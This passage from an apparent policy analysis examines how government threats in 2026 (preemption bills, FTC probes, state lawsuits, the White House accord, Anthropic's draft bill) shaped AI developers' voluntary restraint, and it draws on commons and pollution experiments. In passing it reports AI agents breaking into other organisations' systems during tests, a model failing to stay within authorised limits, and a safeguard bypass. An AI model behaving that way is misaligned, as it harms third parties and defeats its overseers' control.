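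Congress has come closer to preempting state AI laws by statute. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a House draft that would have frozen those laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose it. The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general consumer law and their rules on protecting minors, so the bill would limit state legislatures much more than state prosecutors.

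In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. That month Trahan outlined a version with "floor preemption", which would preserve any state law stricter than the federal one. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

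The choice between a ceiling and a floor affects the threat of regulation as well as the rules. Under a ceiling, a developer that breaks its promises has to worry only about Congress, and one election could again make Congress unlikely to act. Under a floor, it also has to worry about what California or New York might do next. For now nothing has displaced the state laws, so a developer planning a model for 2027 has to assume they will apply.

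### When a broken promise is a deception

The FTC can punish a broken promise under its decades-old law against deceptive practices, but it has to show that the company said or omitted something that would probably mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices. Facebook is the best-known example. It told users they could keep their information private, then shared it. In 2012 the commission obtained an order requiring Facebook to keep its privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first deception, so the penalty came only after Facebook broke the order.

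By 2026 the commission was using this law on frontier developers. It had taken the first steps of an investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their incidents and safeguards and for some marketing material, Engadget reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. At the start of October the commission had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Trump, who was still promising only to encourage AI, said that the Justice Department and other agencies would "rein things in if we have to". The threat of federal executive action thus returned under the same president who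 had weakened it, and filled part of the gap.

Deception law suits some promises better than others. A claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers addresses customers and influences whether they buy. A promise not to train a model above some threshold without certain safeguards appears in a technical policy that few customers read, and a company could argue that it affected nobody's choice. That argument would be weaker for a developer that markets itself to businesses as more careful than its rivals. A company that openly changes its policy before breaching it is even harder to challenge, so it would be hard to build a case on Anthropic's February 2026 revision. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk fills some of this gap because it is written for statements of this kind.

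The commission's remedies can affect more than advertising. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum, which had misled users about facial recognition, delete the models it had trained on their pictures. Nobody has tried this on a frontier model, and it would come only after training.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws and can usually seek penalties for a first offence. On 14 October 2026 eight of them, seven Republicans and one Democrat, each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) observe in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that they "did not wait" for federal rules. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious harm. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, they want penalties and orders against misleading safety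 claims, and they cite the hacking incidents as evidence of how the company manages risk. OpenAI says it has introduced protections for younger users and will keep improving them.

The eight states' suits against OpenAI followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion over children's safety (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), so OpenAI has reason to take the possible cost seriously. But the suits concern how people use a chatbot, and OpenAI could settle them all, add better parental controls and still train its next model as planned.

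### What liability adds

Deception law applies only to companies that have made claims, but liability law lets a victim sue a developer that never promised anything. Families have brought several wrongful-death cases against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to their relatives' deaths. A court deciding whether a company was negligent could also use the industry's published frameworks as a guide to what a careful developer does. A pledge would then set a standard even for companies that had not signed it.

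Lawsuits have well-known weaknesses as a restraint on catastrophic risk. A victim has to show that the model caused the harm, and the money arrives years later. A company also can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster would cost $5 trillion and the company is worth $500 billion, it has no financial reason to care about the other $4.5 trillion. Liability therefore makes a developer more careful about releasing a model that might hurt a few people than about one that might hurt millions.

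Some proposals would use this threat to support private regulation. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants several certifiers to compete, with the government supervising them so that they don't compete by lowering their standards. The scheme depends on developers fearing the courts, even though it resembles self-governance. They would have no reason to join if judges rarely held them responsible for misuse, or if Congress shielded all of them.

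In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose making private regulation compulsory. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would decide what results they want, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark expect the private regulators to invent better ways of testing AI than a government would. This is ordinary hierarchy with private inspectors, and like Ball's scheme it is still a proposal. The Illinois audits will be a modest step towards it.

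### Peers, customers, insurers and investors

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and the cost is similar. Williams and Freund like this clause because it encourages companies to improve together. But it can't do much for the expensive promises. If a rival delayed a model for six months, Anthropic couldn't match that at similar cost, and it would gain customers by not following.

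The cloud companies that sell businesses access to models are the closest equivalents in AI to the console makers and shops that enforced video game ratings. But the largest, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, develop models themselves and have each invested in Anthropic, OpenAI or both. Business customers have more limited aims. Tam advises them to check their contracts for developers' safety and reporting duties, and to make sure they can switch off a system that acts on its own. These steps protect customers from the model they have bought but don't address later models.

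Insurers helped make peer inspection work in nuclear power, but federal law required the utilities to have insurance. No such law applies to AI developers, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers that stop covering AI would have no influence over how companies build models.

Investors have the most direct power over a company's decisions, but the clearest example of its use worked against restraint. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital pressed for his return, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board did not say the dispute was about safety, but it was the only body inside OpenAI that could have stopped a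 model on principle, and it gave way to people whose money depended on the company's growth.

| Who can penalise a developer | For what | Does it reach training or release? | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Breaching the AI Act | Release in the EU, and training only indirectly | Requests for information, with formal proceedings planned |
| California | Not following its own framework, or misleading the public about risk | Only through the company's own rules | One public complaint, no known penalty |
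| New York and Illinois | Similar duties, plus audits in Illinois | Only through the company's own rules | Not yet in force |
| Federal Trade Commission | Deceiving customers | Possibly, by ordering a company to delete a model | Subpoenas |
| State attorneys general | Misleading or harming consumers | Mostly the design of products | Eight suits against OpenAI |
| People harmed | The harm itself | By making a careless release expensive | Several suits pending |
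| Customers, insurers and investors | Whatever they choose | In principle both | Little sign of pressure for restraint |

Only the European Commission can clearly take a finished frontier model off the market because it is dangerous. Nobody in the table can stop a training run in advance, the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can stop a reactor. Most of the activity began after the summer of 2026, by which time models had already attacked other people's computers. The substitutes seem to respond to visible harm, and it is hard to tell how much they restrained anyone before it. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even though California's law was in force and the EU's enforcement powers were five months away.

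### No government above the governments

Börzel and Risse's dilemma is hard to resolve among states. The harm from a model can cross any border, so governments need to cooperate, but no higher authority can impose rules if they don't. The summit pledges were an attempt to govern developers at the international level, and they carried no penalties.

A foreign government can take Washington's place if it controls access to a large market. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has rated how well other countries supervise their airlines, and airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to the United States. Mexico failed in 2021 and recovered its rating in 2023 after reforming its aviation law. The United States had been given no authority over Mexican airlines, but it controlled their access to the American market. The EU's AI Act influences American developers in much the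 same way, through their access to the European market.

The European Commission's threat of fines works less well on a company that earns little in Europe or lets anyone download its models for free. Washington can also retaliate. Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The strength of the Commission's threat therefore depends on how much of a trade dispute European governments will tolerate, and it may be weaker than the 3% fine suggests.

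Private regulators might work across borders without a treaty between governments. Hadfield and Clark imagine one firm holding licences from many countries, which could recognise each other's tests. Each licence would still come from a state with the power to refuse it, so the firm would have no authority over a developer in a country that did not require licensed regulators.

The EU is meanwhile pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes the American midterm results have made one more likely. The letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board for AI. These efforts do not yet bind any government.

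That leaves the fear of disorder, which led Anglo American to provide medical treatment to its workers. The company gained from a healthy workforce whatever other mining companies did. A government that slows its own AI developers benefits much less, because a model built elsewhere can still cause a disaster, and its country may also fall behind. Governments that come to fear the same accident have a reason to agree on limits, but if they fear each other more, each has a reason to hurry because no authority stands above them.

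## Why did AI companies make new promises in 2026 without a federal law?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and one of its reasons was that Washington had little interest in safety. Washington became more interested within about three months. Between May and December, the leading American developers agreed to let the government test their models before release, limited one release at the government's request, suspended some of their training and signed a safety accord at the White House. Congress passed no law on frontier AI in that time.

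The order of events matters here, because a threat can explain a promise only if it came first.

| 2026 | What governments did or threatened | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Treasury and Federal Reserve chiefs warn banks about Anthropic's Mythos model | Anthropic limits Mythos to selected partners |
| May | White House reportedly considers clearing new models in advance | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to government tests |
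| 2 June | Trump signs an order for a voluntary review framework | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic welcome it |
| 12–30 June | Commerce Department restricts access to two Anthropic models | Anthropic turns them off and makes new pledges, and OpenAI limits its next release |
| July | Two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by their agents |
| August | EU enforcement powers begin | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training |
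| September | Opponents block a Senate bill for mandatory review, and the FTC confirms its probe | OpenAI pauses more work, and six companies sign the White House accord |
| October | Eight states sue OpenAI | Anthropic circulates a draft federal bill |
| November to 4 December | Democrats win Congress, and Lori Trahan reworks the FRONTIER Act | Companies attend the launch of the Dumfries House Principles |

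### Restraint that came before the threat

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to a small group of partners, including technology companies and banks. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called in Wall Street's chief executives to warn them about it, according to WHDH's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) traces Trump's June executive order to the same worries.

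Anthropic's restraint came before the government's interest and helped to produce it. That counts against the strong form of the claim, that companies restrain themselves only under threat. The counterexample is modest, though, because Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and a lot of anger if criminals had used Mythos to rob a bank, and California's SB 53 already required it to follow its own safety framework.

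The government took a mild first formal step in May, when the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let its testing office evaluate their models before release and study them afterwards. The office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration might require clearance for new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Those reports can't have prompted the three new agreements, which would have taken more than a day to negotiate, but the companies may well have known what officials were discussing.

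Trump invited AI executives to the Oval Office on 21 May to watch him sign an executive order on AI, then cancelled the signing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and companies had wanted 14.

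Some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But both the May draft and the June order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The companies had made the government's plan less burdensome for themselves by lobbying, without having to restrain themselves first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the order "gets the balance right".

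### A letter from the Commerce Department

Ten days later the administration found another way to stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that used export controls, which normally govern sales of sensitive goods abroad. The letter required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national used Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that the company had just released to the public. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

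Officials believed that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied with the US directive but said that the weakness was minor and that other public models could do the same things. It argued that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*).

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had pledged to deter and address security risks from the models, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones. Anthropic made these promises while its best products were offline, so they were about as voluntary as a settlement with a regulator. Lutnick described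 the process as working with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

That was direct state control, and the threat of it also influenced OpenAI. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter, Altman announced that, at the government's request, OpenAI would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to partners the administration had approved before making it more widely available. OpenAI was under no order to do this, but it had just seen a rival lose its main product overnight. It complained that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

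OpenAI's limited release is the clearest case so far of an executive threat changing what a frontier developer did with a finished model. The threat worked in days, whereas the European Commission's threat to carmakers failed over a decade. Such threats may not keep working, because lawyers doubt that export controls can govern access to AI models, and a court could take this power away from the executive. Outsiders also can't tell whether the technical changes that ended Anthropic's dispute with the department made the company's model any harder to misuse, because neither side described them.

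The June order let the head of the National Security Agency decide which models deserve scrutiny. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had already worried that the government could use that discretion against companies it was in a dispute with, such as Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon. The export controls used a different power, and nobody has shown that the dispute motivated them, but the controls gave companies a reason to want clearer limits on what officials could do.

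### The summer pauses

In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

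OpenAI stopped again after another incident on 20 September, saying it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of the month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

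No court or agency ordered these pauses, and they must have been expensive. They are also in some tension with Anthropic's argument in February that one company stopping would not help anyone. They are the best evidence from 2026 against the strong form of the claim that polycentric governance depends on the threat of state regulation.

The companies still faced government pressure, however. The FTC had already begun to investigate, and the EU could fine developers from 2 August. A Los Angeles Times columnist remarked in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that a human who did what OpenAI's agent did could have faced several felony charges. SB 53 may also have required part of the August pause, though its fine is too small to explain a decision of this size. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during development, not only at release, for a model at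 its highest level of danger, and on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level.

Self-interest explains the pauses at least as well as the law does. An agent that ignores its instructions is a defective product, and manufacturers stop production to fix defects. The pauses were also short. Holden Karnofsky had feared that Anthropic's old promise would require a pause of years, in which rivals would take its customers. Pausing for a few weeks of repairs while another leading developer does the same puts far less business at risk, and it doesn't show that either company would stop for long.

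### Four layers and no penalties

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now wants agencies to use for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems
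2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that people fix the problems it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review notes that it contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It also doesn't define who counts as independent, what an auditor must test, or who may read the results, so a company can choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report private.

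Even so, the accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it requires auditors to check whether a company's safeguards work as a whole. Under Biden, companies promised outside red-teaming of their models, but nobody had to make that broader check. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began with the same weakness. Nuclear utilities, however, could see one another's grades, while under the accord an auditor who finds a serious fault at one developer has to tell only that developer's board.

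Near its end, the accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It also commits the signatories to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Taken literally, this is a promise to behave the same way with or without the threat of a law. The 2023 signatories had promised to keep their commitments only until regulation replaced them.

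### A pledge to keep a law away?

On the day of the signing, opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have made review of advanced models mandatory. A stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July, was pending in the House. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The incidents made the bill more urgent but did not produce it, since Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had already published its forerunner, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June.

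That draft also relied on outside audits. It would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The accord includes outside audits but leaves out the licensing requirement, the schedule, the guaranteed access and the fines. This is roughly what happens in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, in which companies do just enough to persuade people that campaigning for regulation isn't worth the trouble. An election was five weeks away, and in an AP-NORC poll that September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

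The list of signatories supports the same conclusion. Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied in May against an order that was already voluntary, but both signed the accord in September. Meta had refused the EU's code of practice, which a regulator can enforce, but accepted the accord, which nobody can enforce. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting and did not sign, so the pressure to join can't have been overwhelming.

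The White House's role doesn't fit the usual pattern. In the European cases, officials threatened a law and the industry offered a pledge to make them stop. Trump instead encouraged "self-policing" without threatening a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized his terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The president and the companies both wanted an answer to Congress, the states and the voters, and the accord gave them one. One part of the state was therefore helping the industry fend off a law that another part was threatening.

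Although Trump would probably have vetoed a federal law, even a remote threat of one could have justified signing the accord, because signing cost companies little. If signing costs a developer 2 units and the law would cost it 100, signing is worthwhile as soon as it lowers the chance of the law by more than 2 percentage points. As in 2023, legislators who did pass a law might also copy the pledge.

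Companies faced almost no threat of regulation when the newest pledge was made. On 4 December a British foundation published the ten Dumfries House Principles on AI, which grew out of a meeting King Charles held at a Scottish country house in September. One principle is that humans must always control the technology, because the "stakes are ultimate". Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch, but attending did not commit their companies to anything. The principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), and the king has no power to impose one. However, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use his country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to reach a global agreement by November 2027, WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*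 reports. Companies will evidently endorse general principles without any threat, so the weak form has to be about promises that require companies to give something up.

### Why a company would ask for a rule

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, but neither company could take the other two steps alone.

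A hypothetical example illustrates the companies' reasoning. Suppose that slowing down for six months would cost a developer 10 in idle staff and computers and another 50 in customers lost to rivals that keep going. The developer values the slowdown at 20 because it would prevent accidents. If it slows down alone, it loses 60 to gain 20, so it keeps going. If a law slows everyone equally, nobody loses customers, and each developer loses 10 to gain 20. The same calculation therefore leads the developer to lobby for the law and to race until it passes.

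A company in this position doesn't fear the law, so the prospect of one can't frighten it into behaving well. But the prospect could still help by reassuring developers, which would be a sort of shadow of hierarchy. If they expect a binding rule within a year, they have less to gain from rushing ahead now and less to lose from investing early in safeguards that everyone will soon need. If they expect no rule, the pressure to race returns.

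A company could also earn goodwill by asking for regulation with little risk that Congress would pass it. In September, Republicans controlled Congress, and Trump dismissed calls to slow down as the work of "negative forces". OpenAI had a further incentive for its request, because a national law might override the state laws it had opposed since 2024.

### The law Anthropic drafted

By mid-October, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained. A spokesperson said the bill represented proposals Anthropic had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each company periodically and would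 have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

| | White House accord | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the company | An evaluator it chooses | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations |
| Incident reports to the government | Not required | Required | Required |
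| Who can stop a model | Nobody outside the company | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| State laws | Unaffected | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | July version overrides much the same rules, and Trahan's revision only the weaker ones |

Under the draft, a judge could halt a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The draft defines a disaster as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI labs had recently disclosed did that much harm. Because the test concerns future harm, a smaller incident could still count as a warning, but it would be hard to prove in court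 that a disaster was imminent.

The draft would also bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model. This looks like the clause that matters most to Anthropic, because in June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two best models offline with a letter that didn't explain the concern in detail. Under the draft, the department would have to persuade a judge, with evidence, that catastrophe was near. A government that can act on suspicion is more frightening to a developer than one that needs a court order, though it may also be more useful in an emergency.

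Anthropic seems to have wanted a federal law that would bind its rivals, limit the executive threat, and replace some of the state rules it already has to follow. The first aim fits what Amodei had been writing. In June the company had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", so its position depends on whether this law would be strong. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive.

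Anthropic's June draft framework covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Start-ups would be exempt, so the draft doesn't fit well with the common suspicion that Anthropic wants regulation its smaller competitors can't afford, as large companies often do.

### What the new Congress can show

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The threat of legislation is therefore stronger than at any time since the first White House pledges, but it is still limited. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes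 two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A law probably needs Trump's signature, or a place in a bill he can't realistically veto.

Democrats also disagree about AI policy. Their proposals range from incident reports to a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence), and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on preemption. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. Such disagreements make the threat of regulation less credible, as happened in Brussels over PVC and paper.

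Congress can investigate without anybody's signature, and Democratic leaders have promised to. A committee could subpoena the audit reports that the accord lets companies keep private, and ask directors under oath what they did about them. In the earlier example, the threat of a law made the developer keep its promise only if the chance of detection was above 75%, and hearings could bring the chance much closer to that level. If companies suddenly start appointing auditors and board committees as the hearings approach, the hearings will probably be part of the reason.

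The companies' own appeals for regulation will also become easier to judge. Calling for a law in September committed them to little, but in 2027 legislators may offer one. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act is a good test because it would keep stricter state laws in force and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. A developer that mainly wants rules to bind its rivals should be able to support it. One that wants relief from California's rules will support a bill only if it overrides state laws, and one that hoped to delay all regulation will argue for waiting.

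It will be harder to show that the threat makes companies stricter, because public alarm is rising too. The study of drug prices dealt with this problem by comparing companies that had more to lose with those that had less. The June draft would have covered developers with revenue above $500 million, and Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected that to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. If developers just above a threshold like this tighten their policies in 2027 and those just below it don't, fear of the law is a better explanation than public alarm, which affects both groups. There may be too few companies near the threshold for this to work. New York's RAISE Act will also complicate the comparison, because it takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets.

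The most useful evidence on whether these promises depend on the threat of regulation may come if the bills fail. The six signatories promised to keep their controls and audits whether or not anyone required them. If Trump vetoes a law, or the Senate never votes on one, the threat will fade again while the accord is still in place. By then the companies will know what the audits cost.

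## Can pressure from the state weaken voluntary restraint?

A threat of law could make companies less careful by crowding out their own willingness to cooperate. Officials can also press companies to drop their restraints, as the US Defense Department did in 2026 when Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use.

### Firewood and water in Colombia

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) reports experiments testing for crowding out in three rural areas of Colombia in the summer of 1998. The 112 participants depended on nearby forests for wood, and most had known each other for years. They played in groups of eight for real money and earned, on average, a little more than a day's minimum wage.

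In each round, every player privately chose how many months of the year, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting paid better than other work, but it eroded the soil and dirtied the water for the whole group. The group did best if everyone spent one month in the forest, which earned each player 645 points a round. If all eight players thought only of themselves, they would each spend six months there and earn 155 points.

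All 14 groups first played at least eight rounds without talking. Players averaged about 4.4 months in the forest, which was more restrained than purely selfish players would be but much less restrained than they could have been. Nine of the groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds, but they couldn't make threats or agree to share their winnings. The other five groups still couldn't talk, and they now faced a government rule limiting each player to one month in the forest. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected every round and lost 100 points for each extra month if caught.

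The expected fine for an extra month was 6.25 points, but a player whose seven neighbours all obeyed could gain 43 points by taking one. Cardenas and colleagues deliberately made enforcement weak because they thought villagers usually got weak enforcement from the state. Standard theory still predicted that the rule would help a little, by cutting the selfish choice from six months to five.

The rule worked very well for one round, when the average fell below two months. The average then rose as players learned how small the risk was and saw others breaking the rule. In the last three rounds it was 4.13 months, the same as in the three rounds before the rule. By then, players in four of the five groups were acting almost exactly as a selfish player would. They earned 296 points a round, compared with 373 before the rule. The groups that could talk cut their average from 4.39 months to 3.53,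 earned 471 points instead of 370, and kept the improvement to the end.

The fifth group, by contrast, obeyed the same rule almost perfectly and earned 641 points a round, four short of the best possible result. Its members had already been more cooperative than most, so an outside rule may help people who want to cooperate by setting a target.

The evidence for crowding out is also weaker than the averages suggest. No group continued playing under the old conditions, so some of the decline might have happened without the rule, although choices had been steady until then. Over all nine rounds under the rule, the regulated groups earned more than they had before because the early rounds went so well, and losses appeared only at the end.

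Cardenas and colleagues think the villagers had been weighing their own interests against the group's, and that the rule made them more selfish. They suggest that involving local people in a rule might prevent this by reminding them that cheating is more than a game against the government. Rewards may have a similar effect. The paper cites a study by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee in which Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear waste site in their community when nobody offered them compensation.

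### Polluters in a laboratory

Segerson and Wu (2006) make a much better case for threats, using an economic model of farms that pollute the same water. The regulator can measure the total pollution but not each farm's share. It sets a target, lets the farmers meet it however they like, and taxes all of them if they miss it. In the model, the threat can be enough to make the farmers meet the target, so the regulator may never have to collect the tax. But the farmers may also all do nothing because each expects the others to do nothing.

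In *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (2006), Suter, Vossler and colleagues tested the idea on participants at Cornell University. Six players each ran an imaginary farm that would emit 20 units of pollution if nobody intervened. The group's target was 72 units, or 12 each. If the group missed it, for the next three rounds everyone faced a tax of 2,500 tokens on each unit of the group's pollution above a threshold.

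The economists set this threshold below the target so that a group that missed the target would pay a tax even if it met the target later. Cutting from 20 units to 12 cost a player 6,656 tokens a round. With a threshold of 66, a group that missed the target and then cut back to 72 would pay a tax of 15,000 tokens per player in each of the three rounds. With a threshold of 50, the tax would be 55,000. In a third version, the threshold fell by one unit for every unit by which the group had missed the target.

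| Threat | Could players talk? | Rounds out of 18 in which each of the four groups met the target voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (threshold of 66) | No | 6, 0, 0, 0 |
| Severe (threshold of 50) | No | 0, 5, 18, 0 |
| Grows with the size of the miss | No | 0, 0, 0, 14 |
| Severe (threshold of 50) | Yes, for up to five minutes every five rounds | 18, 14, 18, 18 |

Most groups that couldn't talk never met the target voluntarily, although the threat made players pollute less. In the first round under a threat, 58 of the 72 players who couldn't talk cut their pollution to 12 units or below, but one or two who didn't could make their group miss the target. Under the mild threat, players averaged about 15 units in the early voluntary rounds and 17 in the later ones, as they became convinced that others wouldn't do their share.

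The groups that could talk failed only once, when a player typed the wrong number and then apologised to the others. On a scale where 0% is no cuts and 100% is the best result for the farms and the public together, these groups scored 98%. Groups that faced the tax without a voluntary stage scored 82% when the threshold equalled the target. The later journal article, *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010), concludes that the severity of the threatened tax and the chance to communicate are both critical.

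### Why the experiments disagree

Crowding out can happen only where people are already holding back for reasons of their own. Pollution didn't reduce the Cornell players' own earnings, and they didn't cut it at all before the threat. The villagers drank the water in real life, and in the game they were already spending about three months less in the forest than a selfish player would have.

The penalties also differed in how likely they were. At Cornell, the tax followed every time a group missed its target. In Colombia, a player who broke the rule usually went unpunished, and inspections would have had to be about seven times as frequent to make obeying the rule more profitable than breaking it.

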